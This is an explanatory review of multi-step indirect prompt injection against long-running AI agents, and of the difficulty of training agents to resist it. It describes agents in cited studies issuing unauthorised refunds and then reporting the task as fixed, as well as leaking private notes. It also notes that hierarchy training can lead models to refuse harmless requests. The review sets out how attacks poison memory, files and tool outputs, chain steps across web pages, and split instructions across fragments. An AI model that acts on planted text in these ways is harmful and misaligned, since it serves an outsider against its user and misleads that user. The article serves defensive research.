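# Multi-step prompt injection against long-running AI agents and the credit assignment problem

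## Agents, planted instructions and learning from reward

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. It carries out a task by taking actions one at a time and reading the result of each. A long-horizon agent takes tens or hundreds of actions on a single task, and much of what it reads along the way comes from strangers. Anyone who can edit a web page, send an email or share a file that the agent later opens can plant instructions in it, and the agent may follow those instead of its user's. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

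Developers try to train agents to resist planted instructions. One method pits an attacker model, which writes the instructions, against a defender model, which must finish its task without obeying them. Both learn from a reward, often a single score given at the end of the run. That score is easy to interpret if the attack works immediately. But if the harm comes forty actions after the agent read the planted text, or only because text from several files happened to combine, the score reveals little beyond the fact that something went wrong. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each earlier decision contributed to a later result.

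### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

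Suppose a user asks an agent to compare some hotels and email the result to a colleague. The agent searches and opens several pages. When it writes the email, its prompt contains the request, every page it has opened and its own earlier output. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so nothing drops out until the text nears the limit of the context window, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can handle in one call. The harness then compacts the conversation, replacing the long record with a shorter one.

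The full record of a run is its trajectory. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes it as

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

where $o_0$ is the task prompt, each $a_t$ is something the model wrote (a tool call or the final answer) and each later $o_t$ is an observation, the text that came back. A turn is one action together with the observation that follows it. Usage varies on this point: Bolin calls everything between the user's message and the final answer one turn, and a turn in his sense can contain hundreds of tool calls. For a sense of scale, Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, puts agent training runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering setup in which the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

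### Planted text and the instruction hierarchy

The loop explains why injection is possible. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the vulnerability to applications that put developer instructions and third-party data into a single natural-language context, with no reliable way to separate them. The harness labels each message with its origin, but the model has only learned to give those labels weight, and nothing in the loop itself stops a sentence in a tool's output from shaping the next action. A developer couldn't simply block the influence of tool outputs, because the hotel prices also arrive in them.

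In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. An indirect injection involves three parties: a user with a legitimate task, the agent, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch of authority, because text from the outside source influences the agent although its author has no right to direct it. The planted text is the content that the attacker controls, and the insertion point is where it enters the run, whether in a tool response, a page, a file or a memory entry.

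OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a single-step attack. A user asks for the next event on a calendar, and the agent calls the calendar tool, which returns a response containing a planted instruction. The ordinary GPT-5 Mini follows the instruction and prints a phrase announcing that access has been granted. A version with extra training ignores the instruction and names the event. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) formalizes this case, with the attacker poisoning the tool output at step $t$ and the model's tool call at step $t+1$ serving the attacker. The cause is easy to find because the record contains only one insertion point and one bad decision, right next to each other.

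However, *AgentSys* (2026) points out that planted text stays in the agent's working memory even if it fails at first, so the model processes it again at every later decision and the attacker gets another chance each time.

The main defence inside the model is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed it by analogy with operating systems, which give programs different levels of privilege. Language models at the time treated every instruction as if it ran in kernel mode, which has full access to the machine. Under the hierarchy, a model follows the more privileged instruction when two conflict. OpenAI ranks its own rules (system) first, then those of the company that built the application (developer), then the user's requests (user), and finally whatever the tools return (tool). For example, if a developer has set up a maths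 tutor that must not give away answers and a pupil asks for just the answer, the model should help with the first step instead. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) maps the message formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google onto a common order, with system-level instructions above user messages and user messages above tool output.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, gives tool messages and quoted text no authority by default, not just a low rank. Instructions inside them count only if someone higher up has delegated authority to them. Users do delegate, though, and then the ranking is not enough. In one of the document's examples, a user tells the agent to carry out the security procedures on an internal wiki page, but an intruder has added directives to the genuine policy that would switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders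 administrator access. The model should stop and ask. To do so, it has to judge whether the directives fit what the user wanted, which it cannot determine from the type of message.

Models also learn to follow the hierarchy through training, and they follow it unevenly. OpenAI found that GPT-5 Mini's score on a benchmark of conflicts between developers and users rose from 0.83 to 0.95 after training on a dataset of such conflicts. Its win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66. OpenAI also warns that a model trained this way can take the shortcut of refusing harmless requests to score well on safety.

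### Three meanings of "multi-turn"

Papers on attacks use "multi-turn" for three different situations. One is a series of repeated attempts, in which an attacker writes a text, watches what the agent does with it, revises it and tries again. Each attempt may be as simple as the calendar attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker model a tool for doing this. Attack success rate ordinarily means the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches its goal, but in the paper's experiment on repeated queries, a test case counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. That rate rises with the number of attempts, so it is not comparable with a single-attempt rate.

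The term "multi-turn" also covers conversations with a malicious user, who types directly into the chat and works toward a forbidden request over several messages. These attacks involve no honest user and no planted instructions. Wallace and colleagues describe a conversation that begins with ordinary software debugging and drifts toward writing malware.

Delayed and distributed attacks are multi-turn in the remaining sense, because they happen in several stages inside one run. The user is honest. The attacker may have acted only once, before the run began, and the agent's actions carry the attack from one stage to the next. The three situations can overlap (an attacker may need fifty attempts to find a text that works in stages), but only the stages inside a run raise the question of which earlier turn led to the harm.

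### Learning from the outcome of a run

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training changes those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model produces output, a program or another model scores it, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring output more likely and those in low-scoring output less likely. For an agent, the output is a whole run. The simplest score is an outcome reward, a single number given after the run ends, such as 1 if the right comparison reached the right colleague and 0 otherwise. A step reward scores a single turn instead, which requires some way of telling a good turn from a bad one before the result is known.

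Raw scores mislead because tasks differ in difficulty, and success on a task that the model nearly always completes teaches it little. Algorithms therefore compare each score with a baseline. The difference is the advantage, and it sets the direction and the size of the update. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score. For a group of $G$ runs with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of run $i$ is

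$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ is the reward of run $i$ minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token that the model wrote in run $i$ receives this same value. If six of eight runs succeed, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token of a successful run gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each token of a failed run about −1.73. The algorithm makes the tokens of successful runs more likely and those of failed runs less likely. It also limits how much a large change in any token's probability can improve the training objective in one update, and penalizes drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

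When all the runs in a group get the same reward, the formula makes every advantage zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. This happens when an attacker always fails. A rare success, however, gets a very large advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. One success among 64 runs has an advantage of about +7.9. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Zhang gives, omit the division, which rescales all the advantages in a group by the same factor without changing their signs.

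*DeepSeekMath* applied the method to maths problems, where the model writes its answer in one piece. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes the usual extension to agents, which assigns the final reward to every turn the model wrote. Observations remain in the context, but the training objective skips them because the model did not write them. Since every turn receives the final reward, training makes the same successful tool call more likely if the run ends well and less likely if it ends badly, even if the mistake came several turns later.

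### Training an attacker and a defender together

Wallace and colleagues argue that fixed collections of attacks are too small for teaching an agent resistance, so models overfit to the patterns in them and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Co-training, also known as adversarial self-play, replaces the fixed collection with attacks from a second model that keeps learning.

In a typical round, the training software picks a task for the defender, an insertion point, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address. The attacker writes a text, and the software places it at the insertion point and lets the defender continue. When the run ends, the software checks whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished the original task. The software needs the second check because a defender that refused everything would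 pass the first but be useless. It then calculates each model's reward and updates the model. As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another, which gives the defender something new to learn from.

In this loop, the attacker generates the planted text, so training adjusts the probability of the text's tokens. The defender receives that text as an observation, and training changes only what the defender writes in response.

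For the calendar attack, rewards from the end of the run are good enough, because very few steps separate the planted text from the harm. In a delayed attack, the harmful action comes several turns or sessions after the agent read the planted text, with perhaps dozens of ordinary actions in between. GRPO gives all these actions the same advantage. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. If the scored run stops before the harm occurs, the defender is even rewarded for a run in which the attack was already under way. In a distributed attack, the attacker divides the planted text among several pages, files or tools. Each piece may do nothing by itself, so a reward for the combination does not show which pieces the attack needed. Reading the log afterwards is of limited help because, according to *From Agent Traces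 to Trust* (2026), a flat log may show that an agent fetched a web page and later called an email tool, but not whether the recipient or text of the email came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

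## Planted text that takes effect later

In the calendar attack, the planted text was an order, and the agent obeyed it at the next step. In a delayed attack, the attacker can instead plant a false statement about the task. The agent accepts it and, several turns later, takes a harmful action that the statement seems to justify. Training an agent to ignore orders in tool outputs may not help much against this, because the agent still relies on tool outputs for facts.

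### The refund case

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated shop. The user asks an agent to reconcile refunds against the shop's records of orders, payments and returns. Without an attacker, the agent issues two refunds that the task allows and flags another order as already refunded.

In the attacked run, the attacker controls part of a tool's output. After the agent issues the first of the two legitimate refunds, the tool's response ends with an extra passage formatted as a reconciliation digest. According to the digest, the payment processor returned the earlier refund on the flagged order, so the customer never got the money. The agent checks the order, amount and payee against genuine records in its workspace. It then accepts the claim, concludes that the shop still owes the customer, and issues a third refund, of $3,612.59. This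 refund comes three material steps after the digest entered the run. A material step is one that takes in, passes on or acts on the planted text's influence. The agent's final report lists the refund as a problem it has fixed and is otherwise complete.

The agent's checks were sensible, but they covered the wrong facts. An attacker can copy a real order number, amount and payee, and a lookup will then confirm all three. The digest's false claim was that the refund had bounced. The payment record, which the task had named as a source to rely on, still showed the order as refunded. That should have counted against a new payment, but it was also consistent with the digest, since a bounced refund would first have been recorded as a refund. Liu and colleagues distinguish between two uses of the digest. Copying an amount from a tool's response is ordinary work for an agent, but treating the response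 as the reason to pay lets whoever wrote it influence the decision.

A user who read the report would find the work they asked for, plus one extra refund with a plausible explanation. Completing the task is therefore not evidence that the agent avoided the attack.

### How a claim survives until the agent acts on it

The refund attack has four parts. The agent reads the planted text. It then adopts the claim as a premise, in this run by repeating in one of its own messages that the order was unpaid. The premise stays available while the agent does other things, and the agent later takes an action based on it.

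Adoption matters because it changes how the claim is labelled. The harness marks the digest as tool output, which has little or no authority under the instruction hierarchy, but it marks the agent's message as the agent's own. When the model later rereads the run, it sees the claim both in tool output and in what looks like its own conclusion. Liu and colleagues note that an agent may read a passage early, adopt it later in its own words and apply it only when it acts. Their proposed auditing method therefore treats even the agent's own earlier output as text an attacker may have influenced.

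The model can reread the original tool response only while it remains in the context window, and a summary can remove it. Suppose the refund run had been much longer, and the harness had compacted it before the third refund. The tool response contained an unverified statement about a processor. The agent's working note might shorten this to a failed refund on one order, and the compacted record might list one refund outstanding. Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the last no longer shows that the claim came from the end of a tool response or that nobody confirmed it. An agent starting from that record would see an unfinished task and have no particular reason to investigate. Whether this happens in practice depends on what the harness tells the model to keep when it compacts the conversation.

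### Staged attacks on Claude Code and Codex

Liu and colleagues call attacks like this one staged prompt injection, and they define it by three conditions:

- **Context-aware.** The attacker has tailored the text and its placement to the particular task and workflow.
- **Multi-step.** At least two causally connected stages of the run each contribute materially to the attacker's goal. Cutting one instruction into fragments doesn't qualify, and neither does planting extra copies that have no effect.
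- **Task-preserving.** The agent carries on with its main work and delivers the type of result the user asked for, though the content may be wrong.

Their threat model lets the attacker plant text in six places: tool outputs, tool descriptions, memory, existing files, new files, and skills, which are instruction files that describe a procedure for the agent. Each attack uses only one of the six, but may plant text in several locations within it. The attacker can't alter the model, the tools' code, the permissions or the log, and can't act as the agent. Any harm must therefore come through an action the agent takes with permissions it already has. The attacker may know or guess the user's task and may rehearse on a similar agent beforehand. Once the real run starts, the attacker can't watch it or change the text. The attacker's goal must be concrete, chosen in advance, and outside what the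 user's task authorizes.

To find attacks that meet these conditions, the researchers first recorded 320 ordinary runs on each of two commercial agents, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) running Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex running GPT-5.5. The tasks came from eight settings, including mail and calendar, code review, system administration and finance. The researchers also defined seven kinds of attack goal, such as exposing data, changing the parameters of a permitted action, or writing something into lasting memory.

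Four models then automated the attacker's work. A Designer read the task and the full record of the ordinary run, then wrote a scheme that specified the text to plant, where to plant it, the attacker's goal and a proposed series of steps leading to it. A second model rejected schemes that were clearly infeasible for such an attacker. The software froze each remaining scheme, planted the text in a clean copy of the original environment, and let the agent do the same task again without a script. A Judge then examined both runs and counted a success only if evidence in the record showed that the agent had reached the attacker's goal because of the planted text. After a failure, a fourth model diagnosed the problem, and the Designer used that diagnosis to write a new scheme.

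The refund attack shows how useful the ordinary run is to the Designer. From that run, the Designer learned that the agent would call the refund tool and would flag one order as already refunded. The digest relied on both facts.

| Stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 320 | 320 |
| Combinations of run, goal and place tried | 837 | 1,016 |
| Attempts | 983 | 1,485 |
| Attempts in which the agent ran | 834 | 1,236 |
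| Successful attacks | 505 | 765 |
| Successful attacks that were also multi-step and task-preserving | 502 | 757 |
| Selected for final review | 256 | 256 |
| Confirmed | 240 | 239 |

The selection kept at most one attack per ordinary run. In the final review, human reviewers with model assistance removed 29 attacks whose success did not hold up and 4 that had worked through a single step, which left 479. Of these, 62 have two material steps, 237 have three and 180 have four or more. The agent delivered the full original result in 387 of them and an altered or shortened one in the other 92. Liu and colleagues paired each attack with its ordinary run and used the pairs to build a labelled benchmark for auditors.

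Liu and colleagues warn against reading the counts as success rates for staged attacks, such as 60% on Claude Code (505 of 837) or 75% on Codex. Some combinations got one attempt and others got up to three. The scheduler prioritised the combinations of goal and place that it had used least, and failures informed later attempts. The 479 confirmed attacks include only successes by design. For the same reasons, the counts don't show which agent is safer.

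The experiment shows that staged attacks are possible on two widely used agents, across every setting, goal and place tested. It doesn't establish how often one fixed text would work if the agent ran the task again, or whether it would work on a task the Designer had not seen. The Designer could also read a complete record of the same agent doing the same task from the same starting point. The threat model allows for this rehearsal, but many real attackers would have less information and would have to guess more.

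*ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between keeping planted text inconspicuous and getting the agent to carry it out over many dependent actions. An attacker can put the whole plan into one explicit instruction, but to keep its hold over many rounds of planning, the instruction has to be stronger, more detailed or repeated, which makes it easier to detect. Spreading the intent over several inputs or stages is harder to detect, but the agent must meet the parts in the right order and carry each one forward, and a single deviation can end the attack. As an illustration, if each dependent action goes the attacker's way with probability 0.9, independently of the others, three such actions all succeed about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$), and ten succeed about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

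The refund digest seems to avoid part of this trade-off. Liu and colleagues classify its role as framing rather than instruction. The agent worked out the remedy itself, so the planted text did not have to spell out the steps. A capable agent that readily tries to fix problems may complete this kind of chain more reliably than one that needs directions, although the experiment did not test that.

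### Delay across sessions

The attacks described so far happen within one run. When a session ends, the harness clears the context window, and planted text that exists only there disappears. A persistent attack survives because the agent writes the attacker's claim to memory or to a file. A later session then brings the claim back into context, and the agent acts on it.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, shows how little the attacker needs for the middle stage. It keeps its memory in editable text files and loads them automatically at the start of each session. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, write the starting context as

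$$C_0 = W \parallel u$$

where $W$ is the content of the memory files, $u$ is the user's instruction, and the bars mean that one text follows the other. If the agent saves an attacker's claim during one session, $W$ becomes a poisoned version $W_1^*$. The next session then starts from $W_1^* \parallel u_b$, where $u_b$ is a harmless new request. The attacker has no further part to play. The memory files hold preferences that the user confirmed, summaries that the system wrote and claims from outside sources, all loaded together with no indication of how much authority each one has. A claim whose origin the agent failed to record is now part of the background to every task.

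A tester has to clear the conversation to check that an effect passes through storage. In several tests in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), the tester plants text in one session and then restarts the agent's gateway, which clears the conversation but leaves the files on disk. The tester then makes a harmless request and looks for signs of the planted text in the agent's behaviour.

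Ma and colleagues first measured how much a sentence in memory influences an agent when there is no attack. They put a plausible writing convention in the agent's memory, to add a short review of risks and assumptions to its documents, and then gave the agent 30 office tasks. It followed the convention in 14 of them, compared with none when the convention was absent. The number fell to zero when the user's instruction overrode the convention, and to 4 when memory also contained a policy against unrequested additions. So the model doesn't treat memory as binding, but it tends to follow memory when nothing contradicts it. A user can't easily write a contradicting instruction in advance, because that requires knowing what the unwanted behaviour will be.

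The attacks then used the same route. In each trial, the agent encountered the attacker's text in an email, a chat post, a forum or a shop listing while doing legitimate work, and a new session then began. In two scenarios the attack adds an action the user never requested, and in the other two it changes which source the agent trusts. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 15 trials per cell.

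| What the poisoned memory does later | Success, user-triggered setting | Success, scheduled setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a hidden copy of emails to an extra address | 80% | 60% |
| Copies chat posts to an extra destination | 87% | 100% |
| Redirects a lookup to a source the attacker prefers | 100% | 100% |
| Misleads a lookup on a shopping site | 67% | 53% |

Across four models, 372 of 480 attacks succeeded. In the email and chat scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent also completed the user's task in every successful attack, so a user checking the result would have seen nothing missing. In the shopping scenario, the agent saved the attacker's claim in every trial, but the later session went wrong in only slightly more than half of them. The first session showed no visible harm in any trial, so scoring it by visible harm would not have revealed the attack.

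Ma and colleagues propose a defence called ZoneClaw, which stores outside claims in a low-trust area of memory that the planning and acting parts of the agent can't read. A separate process can promote a claim to trusted memory only after checking it against content that the attacker can't write to. With ZoneClaw, successful attacks fell from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the agent still completed 458 of the later tasks. The attackers' claims mostly remained in storage, which supports the view that the danger lies more in letting a stored claim guide actions than in storing it. The prototype enforces the separation through prompts and tool permissions rather than through the operating system, so it tests the idea rather than a hardened product.

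### Memory that the agent searches

Many agents search their memory and retrieve only the entries that resemble the current request, so an attacker's poisoned entry has to come up at the right moment. AgentPoison (2024) and MINJA (2025) are two early attacks on such agents. AgentPoison poisons an agent's memory or knowledge base so that a later search returns the attacker's material. MINJA needs no direct access to the memory. According to Zhao and colleagues, the attacker submits ordinary user queries that cause the agent to store malicious records, and a victim's later query retrieves them.

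In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which the attacker has no access to the agent and can only influence content it processes, such as emails, code comments or web pages. An attacker model writes statements of at most 15 words that look like the user's preferences. A judge model scores how inconspicuous each one is on a five-point scale, and only those scoring at least 3.5 are kept. The agent's memory system extracts preferences automatically, so it may store the statement as something the user wants. In a later session, the agent receives a risky request that it would normally refuse. The memory system retrieves the planted preference, which now looks like a reason to comply.

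The attack succeeded in 38.8% of cases on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 51.3% on GPT-5.1. Across all six models tested, the rate ranged from 34.6% for Llama 3.1 to 67.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Jiang and colleagues also tested planting a malicious task in tool outputs within a single run, leading up to it over several steps. That attack succeeded in 0% of cases on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 21.5% on GPT-5.1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet could evidently resist a planted task and still act on a planted preference. The two tests use different tasks, so the size of the gap between their success rates is not very informative.

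Repeating the user's prompt at every round cut the attack success rate to 8.1% on Claude 4.5 and 27.0% on GPT-5.1, while a classifier that looks for malicious instructions in retrieved data cut it only to 32.7% and 38.5%. The classifier's weaker result is roughly what one would expect if the planted text reads like a preference and contains nothing resembling an instruction.

These rates describe an earlier generation of models, since newer ones have superseded both Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The later request in *AgentLAB* is also harmful in itself, so the test measures whether a false memory can overturn a refusal. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the later request is harmless and the memory corrupts how the agent carries it out. Their higher rates on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore don't show that models have become more vulnerable. Liu and colleagues confirmed some attacks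 planted in memory against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, but this shows only that such attacks can work.

### Poisoned workspace files

An agent with access to a computer also reads project notes, configuration files, policies and skills, and any of these can carry a planted rule from one session to the next. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClawTrojan, a benchmark built around such files, with 339 attacks and 23 harmless or borderline controls. In one example, a project note requires a short diagnostic block in every release report, and a configuration file later defines that block as text copied from the user's private notes. When the user asks for a release report, the agent copies private text into a shared document. This attack is distributed as well as delayed, and neither file looks dangerous when read separately.

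Tan and colleagues measured both the share of individual steps at which the attack compromised the agent and the share of attacks that compromised it at every malicious step. With no defence, these shares were 95.5% and 89.1% for GPT-5.4, 90.1% and 76.7% for GLM-5.1, and 88.0% and 74.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Attacks from two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, never succeeded against GPT-5.4 in their preliminary tests.

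The comparison is not entirely fair, because the team tuned the benchmark's attacks on GPT-5.4 but did not tune the older ones this way. While building the benchmark, they ran each attack on GPT-5.4 and repaired it if it failed to produce the expected result. They then ran a lighter check on GLM-5.1. The DeepSeek figures are still high, and they are probably a better guide because the validation did not use that model.

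ClawTrojan tests the steps of an attack separately, each from its own saved copy of the workspace with the poisoned content already in place. A result at the fourth step therefore shows what the agent does if the first three have gone the attacker's way. An 89.1% rate for complete attacks means that the agent failed every one of these tests in 89.1% of attacks. It doesn't measure how many attacks would get from the first planted sentence to the final harm in one continuous run, where an attack that failed early might never reach the later steps.

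The same paper's defence, DASGuard, tries to address the problem of lost origins. It looks for text in sensitive files that could direct the agent's behaviour, traces the text to its source, and removes it or blocks the action if no trusted source authorized it. This reduced the step rate on GPT-5.4 from 95.5% to 15.8%. Tan and colleagues then disabled parts of the defence one at a time. The rate rose to 20.1% without the record of findings from earlier steps, and to 92.7% without the labels showing where each piece of text came from. DASGuard also wrongly intervened in 13.0% of the clean steps, compared with 1.1% for the undefended agent, and it works only if the harness can track the source of text as the agent copies and rewrites it.

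## Attacks spread across several pages, files or tools

Most tests of indirect prompt injection give the attacker one place to write. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition with 41 scenarios where agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Each scenario had one insertion point, in an email, file or web page, and the attacker had to fit the whole attack into it.

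A distributed attack is planted in several places and can take two forms. In a chain, each piece leads the agent to the next through steps that resemble ordinary work, so the agent must comply several times in a row. In a split, such as the poisoned project note and configuration file in ClawTrojan, no piece contains the whole instruction. The agent may need to comply only once, but it must first read and connect all the necessary pieces.

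### Chains

StepJack is a simple chain attack on agents that operate a computer. Xiong, Chen and colleagues explain in *SIR* (2026) that the attacker breaks a harmful goal into innocuous-looking steps and spreads them over linked pages. Language models judge and refine different ways of dividing the goal, and a test agent then checks that the steps can be carried out. This all happens in advance, and StepJack doesn't revise the attack based on how the target agent reacts, so a refusal at one page can leave the later pages useless.

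An agent is more likely to reject a harmful request that has nothing to do with the user's task. Task injection, one of the attacks Jiang and colleagues designed for AgentLAB, is meant to get around this. A planner model lists the tool calls that the user's task and the attacker's task each require, then looks for actions that could connect them. If the user wants an event added to a calendar and the attacker wants an email sent, searching the inbox is a plausible next step after adding the event, and it makes sending an email seem less out of place. In a longer example, the user asks the agent to read a web page, where planted text directs it to an inbox. A message there directs it to a page the attacker controls, which presents unauthorized changes to a Slack workspace as the fix for an error.

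AgentLAB contains 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, and task injection is one of its five attack types. In two of the others, the user is the attacker. An attacker model carries out the planner's scheme, watches what the agent does and rewrites the planted text in response, while a judge model checks whether the harmful task is complete. This attacker has more power than the one in the staged attacks on Claude Code and Codex, where the software fixed the planted text before the run began. Someone who has planted text in a stranger's inbox could rarely watch the agent read it and then edit what it reads next.

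Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the refund case, studied chains against browser agents in *WebTrap*. They began with a pilot test in which one simple planted instruction asked the agent to take a detour through a simulated website and then return to the user's task. The detour lasted either one step or several, and the team ran each version 50 times at each of two navigation depths, 6 and 10. In every setting, agents sometimes completed the detour and returned, but they completed the longer detour less often. The attacker's effort was the same in both cases, so the extra steps made the attack weaker here.

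The full WebTrap attack places up to three pieces of text along the agent's route. The text on the starting page looks like navigation advice and doesn't mention the attacker's goal. Further along, a second piece presents that goal as something the agent must finish before it can complete the user's task. The last piece, at the entrance to a restricted area, openly tells the agent to go in, do what the attacker wants, then come back and resume the user's task. The attacker knows the layout of the visible pages but not the user's exact request or what is inside the restricted area. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task.

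The restricted area makes it easy to see when the agent has gone off course. *WebTrap* found that the agent took a longer series of hijacked actions when the attack intervened earlier, and that agents became easier to hijack as they navigated deeper. Standard defences reduced the attack's success only by severely damaging the agent's ability to do the user's task. *WebTrap* attributes this to the attack tying the user's goal and the attacker's so closely together that the defences can't separate them.

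### The arithmetic of a chain

Let $S_k$ be the event that the agent carries out step $k$ as the attacker wants. A chain of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{chain}) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_n \mid S_1, \dots, S_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the chance that the agent carries out one step, given that it has carried out all the earlier ones. If the steps are independent and each has the same probability $q$, the product is $q^n$.

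An attacker can succeed more often by splitting a harmful goal into steps that the agent will usually accept. Suppose an agent would grant a harmful request 2% of the time if the attacker made it openly. The attacker instead splits the goal into five steps, and the agent carries out each one 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, all five succeed about 33% of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), roughly sixteen times the rate for the open request.

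A chain of $n$ steps, each succeeding with probability $q$, is more likely to work than an open request with success probability $p$ when $q^n > p$. With $p$ at 2% and $q$ at 80%, the attacker could use up to 17 steps and still have better odds than with the open request. But if the agent granted the open request 41% of the time, a five-step chain with the same $q$ would do worse, and each step would need to succeed about 84% of the time to match the open request.

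Dividing the goal into more steps can also make the attack less likely to succeed. To go from five steps to ten with the same overall chance of success, the attacker would have to raise the success rate of each step from 80% to about 89%. If the agent is no more likely to accept the smaller steps than the larger ones, each added step lowers the overall chance. And if the agent would still grant the final request only 2% of the time, the harmless steps before it help only if they change how the agent responds to that request.

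The 33% figure assumes that the five steps succeed or fail independently. If each step succeeds in 80% of runs, the whole chain could succeed in as many as 80% of runs, if all the steps fail in the same runs, or in none, if each step fails in a different fifth of them. Measuring each step separately can't show where in that range a real attack falls. The WebTrap findings suggest that complying with earlier steps can make an agent more likely to comply with later ones, since agents that had navigated further were easier to hijack. An agent that grew suspicious at the third step and then reread the first two would instead make the chain less likely to succeed.

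In some distributed attacks, no piece has to lead to the next, so the chance of success isn't the product of each piece's chance. AgentLAB also includes one such attack, objective drifting, in which the attacker plants many small nudges. For example, the user tells a shopping agent to choose cheaper products, while planted text in product descriptions and search results promotes a brand. The agent may never read some of the nudges, which weakens the attack but doesn't necessarily end it. Adding more nudges can therefore help the attacker, unlike adding steps to a chain.

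### Instructions that exist only in pieces

*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would assemble a harmful instruction from two fragments. If the goal is to send a confidential report to an outsider, one fragment might identify the report and the other the recipient. A third piece, the reconstruction cue, tells the agent to find the fragments, combine them and act on the result. The cue can't mention the goal's action, target, tool or data, and neither fragment may contain the complete instruction. The attacker hides the fragments in long filler text, usually 8,000 tokens, and puts the cue at the end.

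The researchers then used an automated search to improve the attack. The search starts with nine versions and runs the target agent on each. A judge model scores how far each version got, and another model uses those results to rewrite the fragments and the cue. This continues until an attack works or progress stops, with at most 129 agent runs per goal. The reported success rates are therefore closer to the share of goals for which the search found a working attack than to the chance that one attempt would succeed.

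The experiment covered seven models in simulated email, GitHub and Slack environments, with 81 combinations of task and attack goal per model. The researchers compared the split attack with one that states the whole instruction openly, uses no filler, and was developed with the same kind of search and feedback. They also tested placing the fragments in separate tool outputs. The table gives the success rates. Both split versions used 8,000 tokens of filler.

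| Model | Whole instruction | Split within one source | Split across tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

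The headline success rate of 61.4% is for fragments that arrive together in the same retrieved content. This is not yet a distributed attack, because an attacker who controls one long document could do it. When the fragments arrived in separate tool outputs, the split instruction succeeded more often than the whole instruction on four models, equally often on one and less often on two. On Qwen, the success rate fell from 71.6% to 3.7%. Doubling the filler to 16,000 tokens raised the average for separate outputs from 40.7% to 47.6%, but still no attack succeeded on GPT-5.6-Luna.

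The version with separate outputs also needed extra help, so the researchers repeated each fragment three times in its own output and added an opening passage that encouraged the agent to remember and combine related information. They optimized that passage along with the fragments and the cue. The two split columns therefore differ in more than where the fragments appear.

To find out why splitting helped, Lee and colleagues reran the search with the same budget on the four models with the largest gains, testing whole and split instructions with and without filler. Without filler, the whole instruction succeeded 29.3% of the time on average and the split one never succeeded. With 8,000 tokens of filler, the averages were 25.3% for the whole instruction and 75.3% for the split one. Splitting therefore helped only when filler separated the fragments. This may be because a model treats adjacent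 fragments as a complete and rather suspicious instruction, but the experiment didn't test this.

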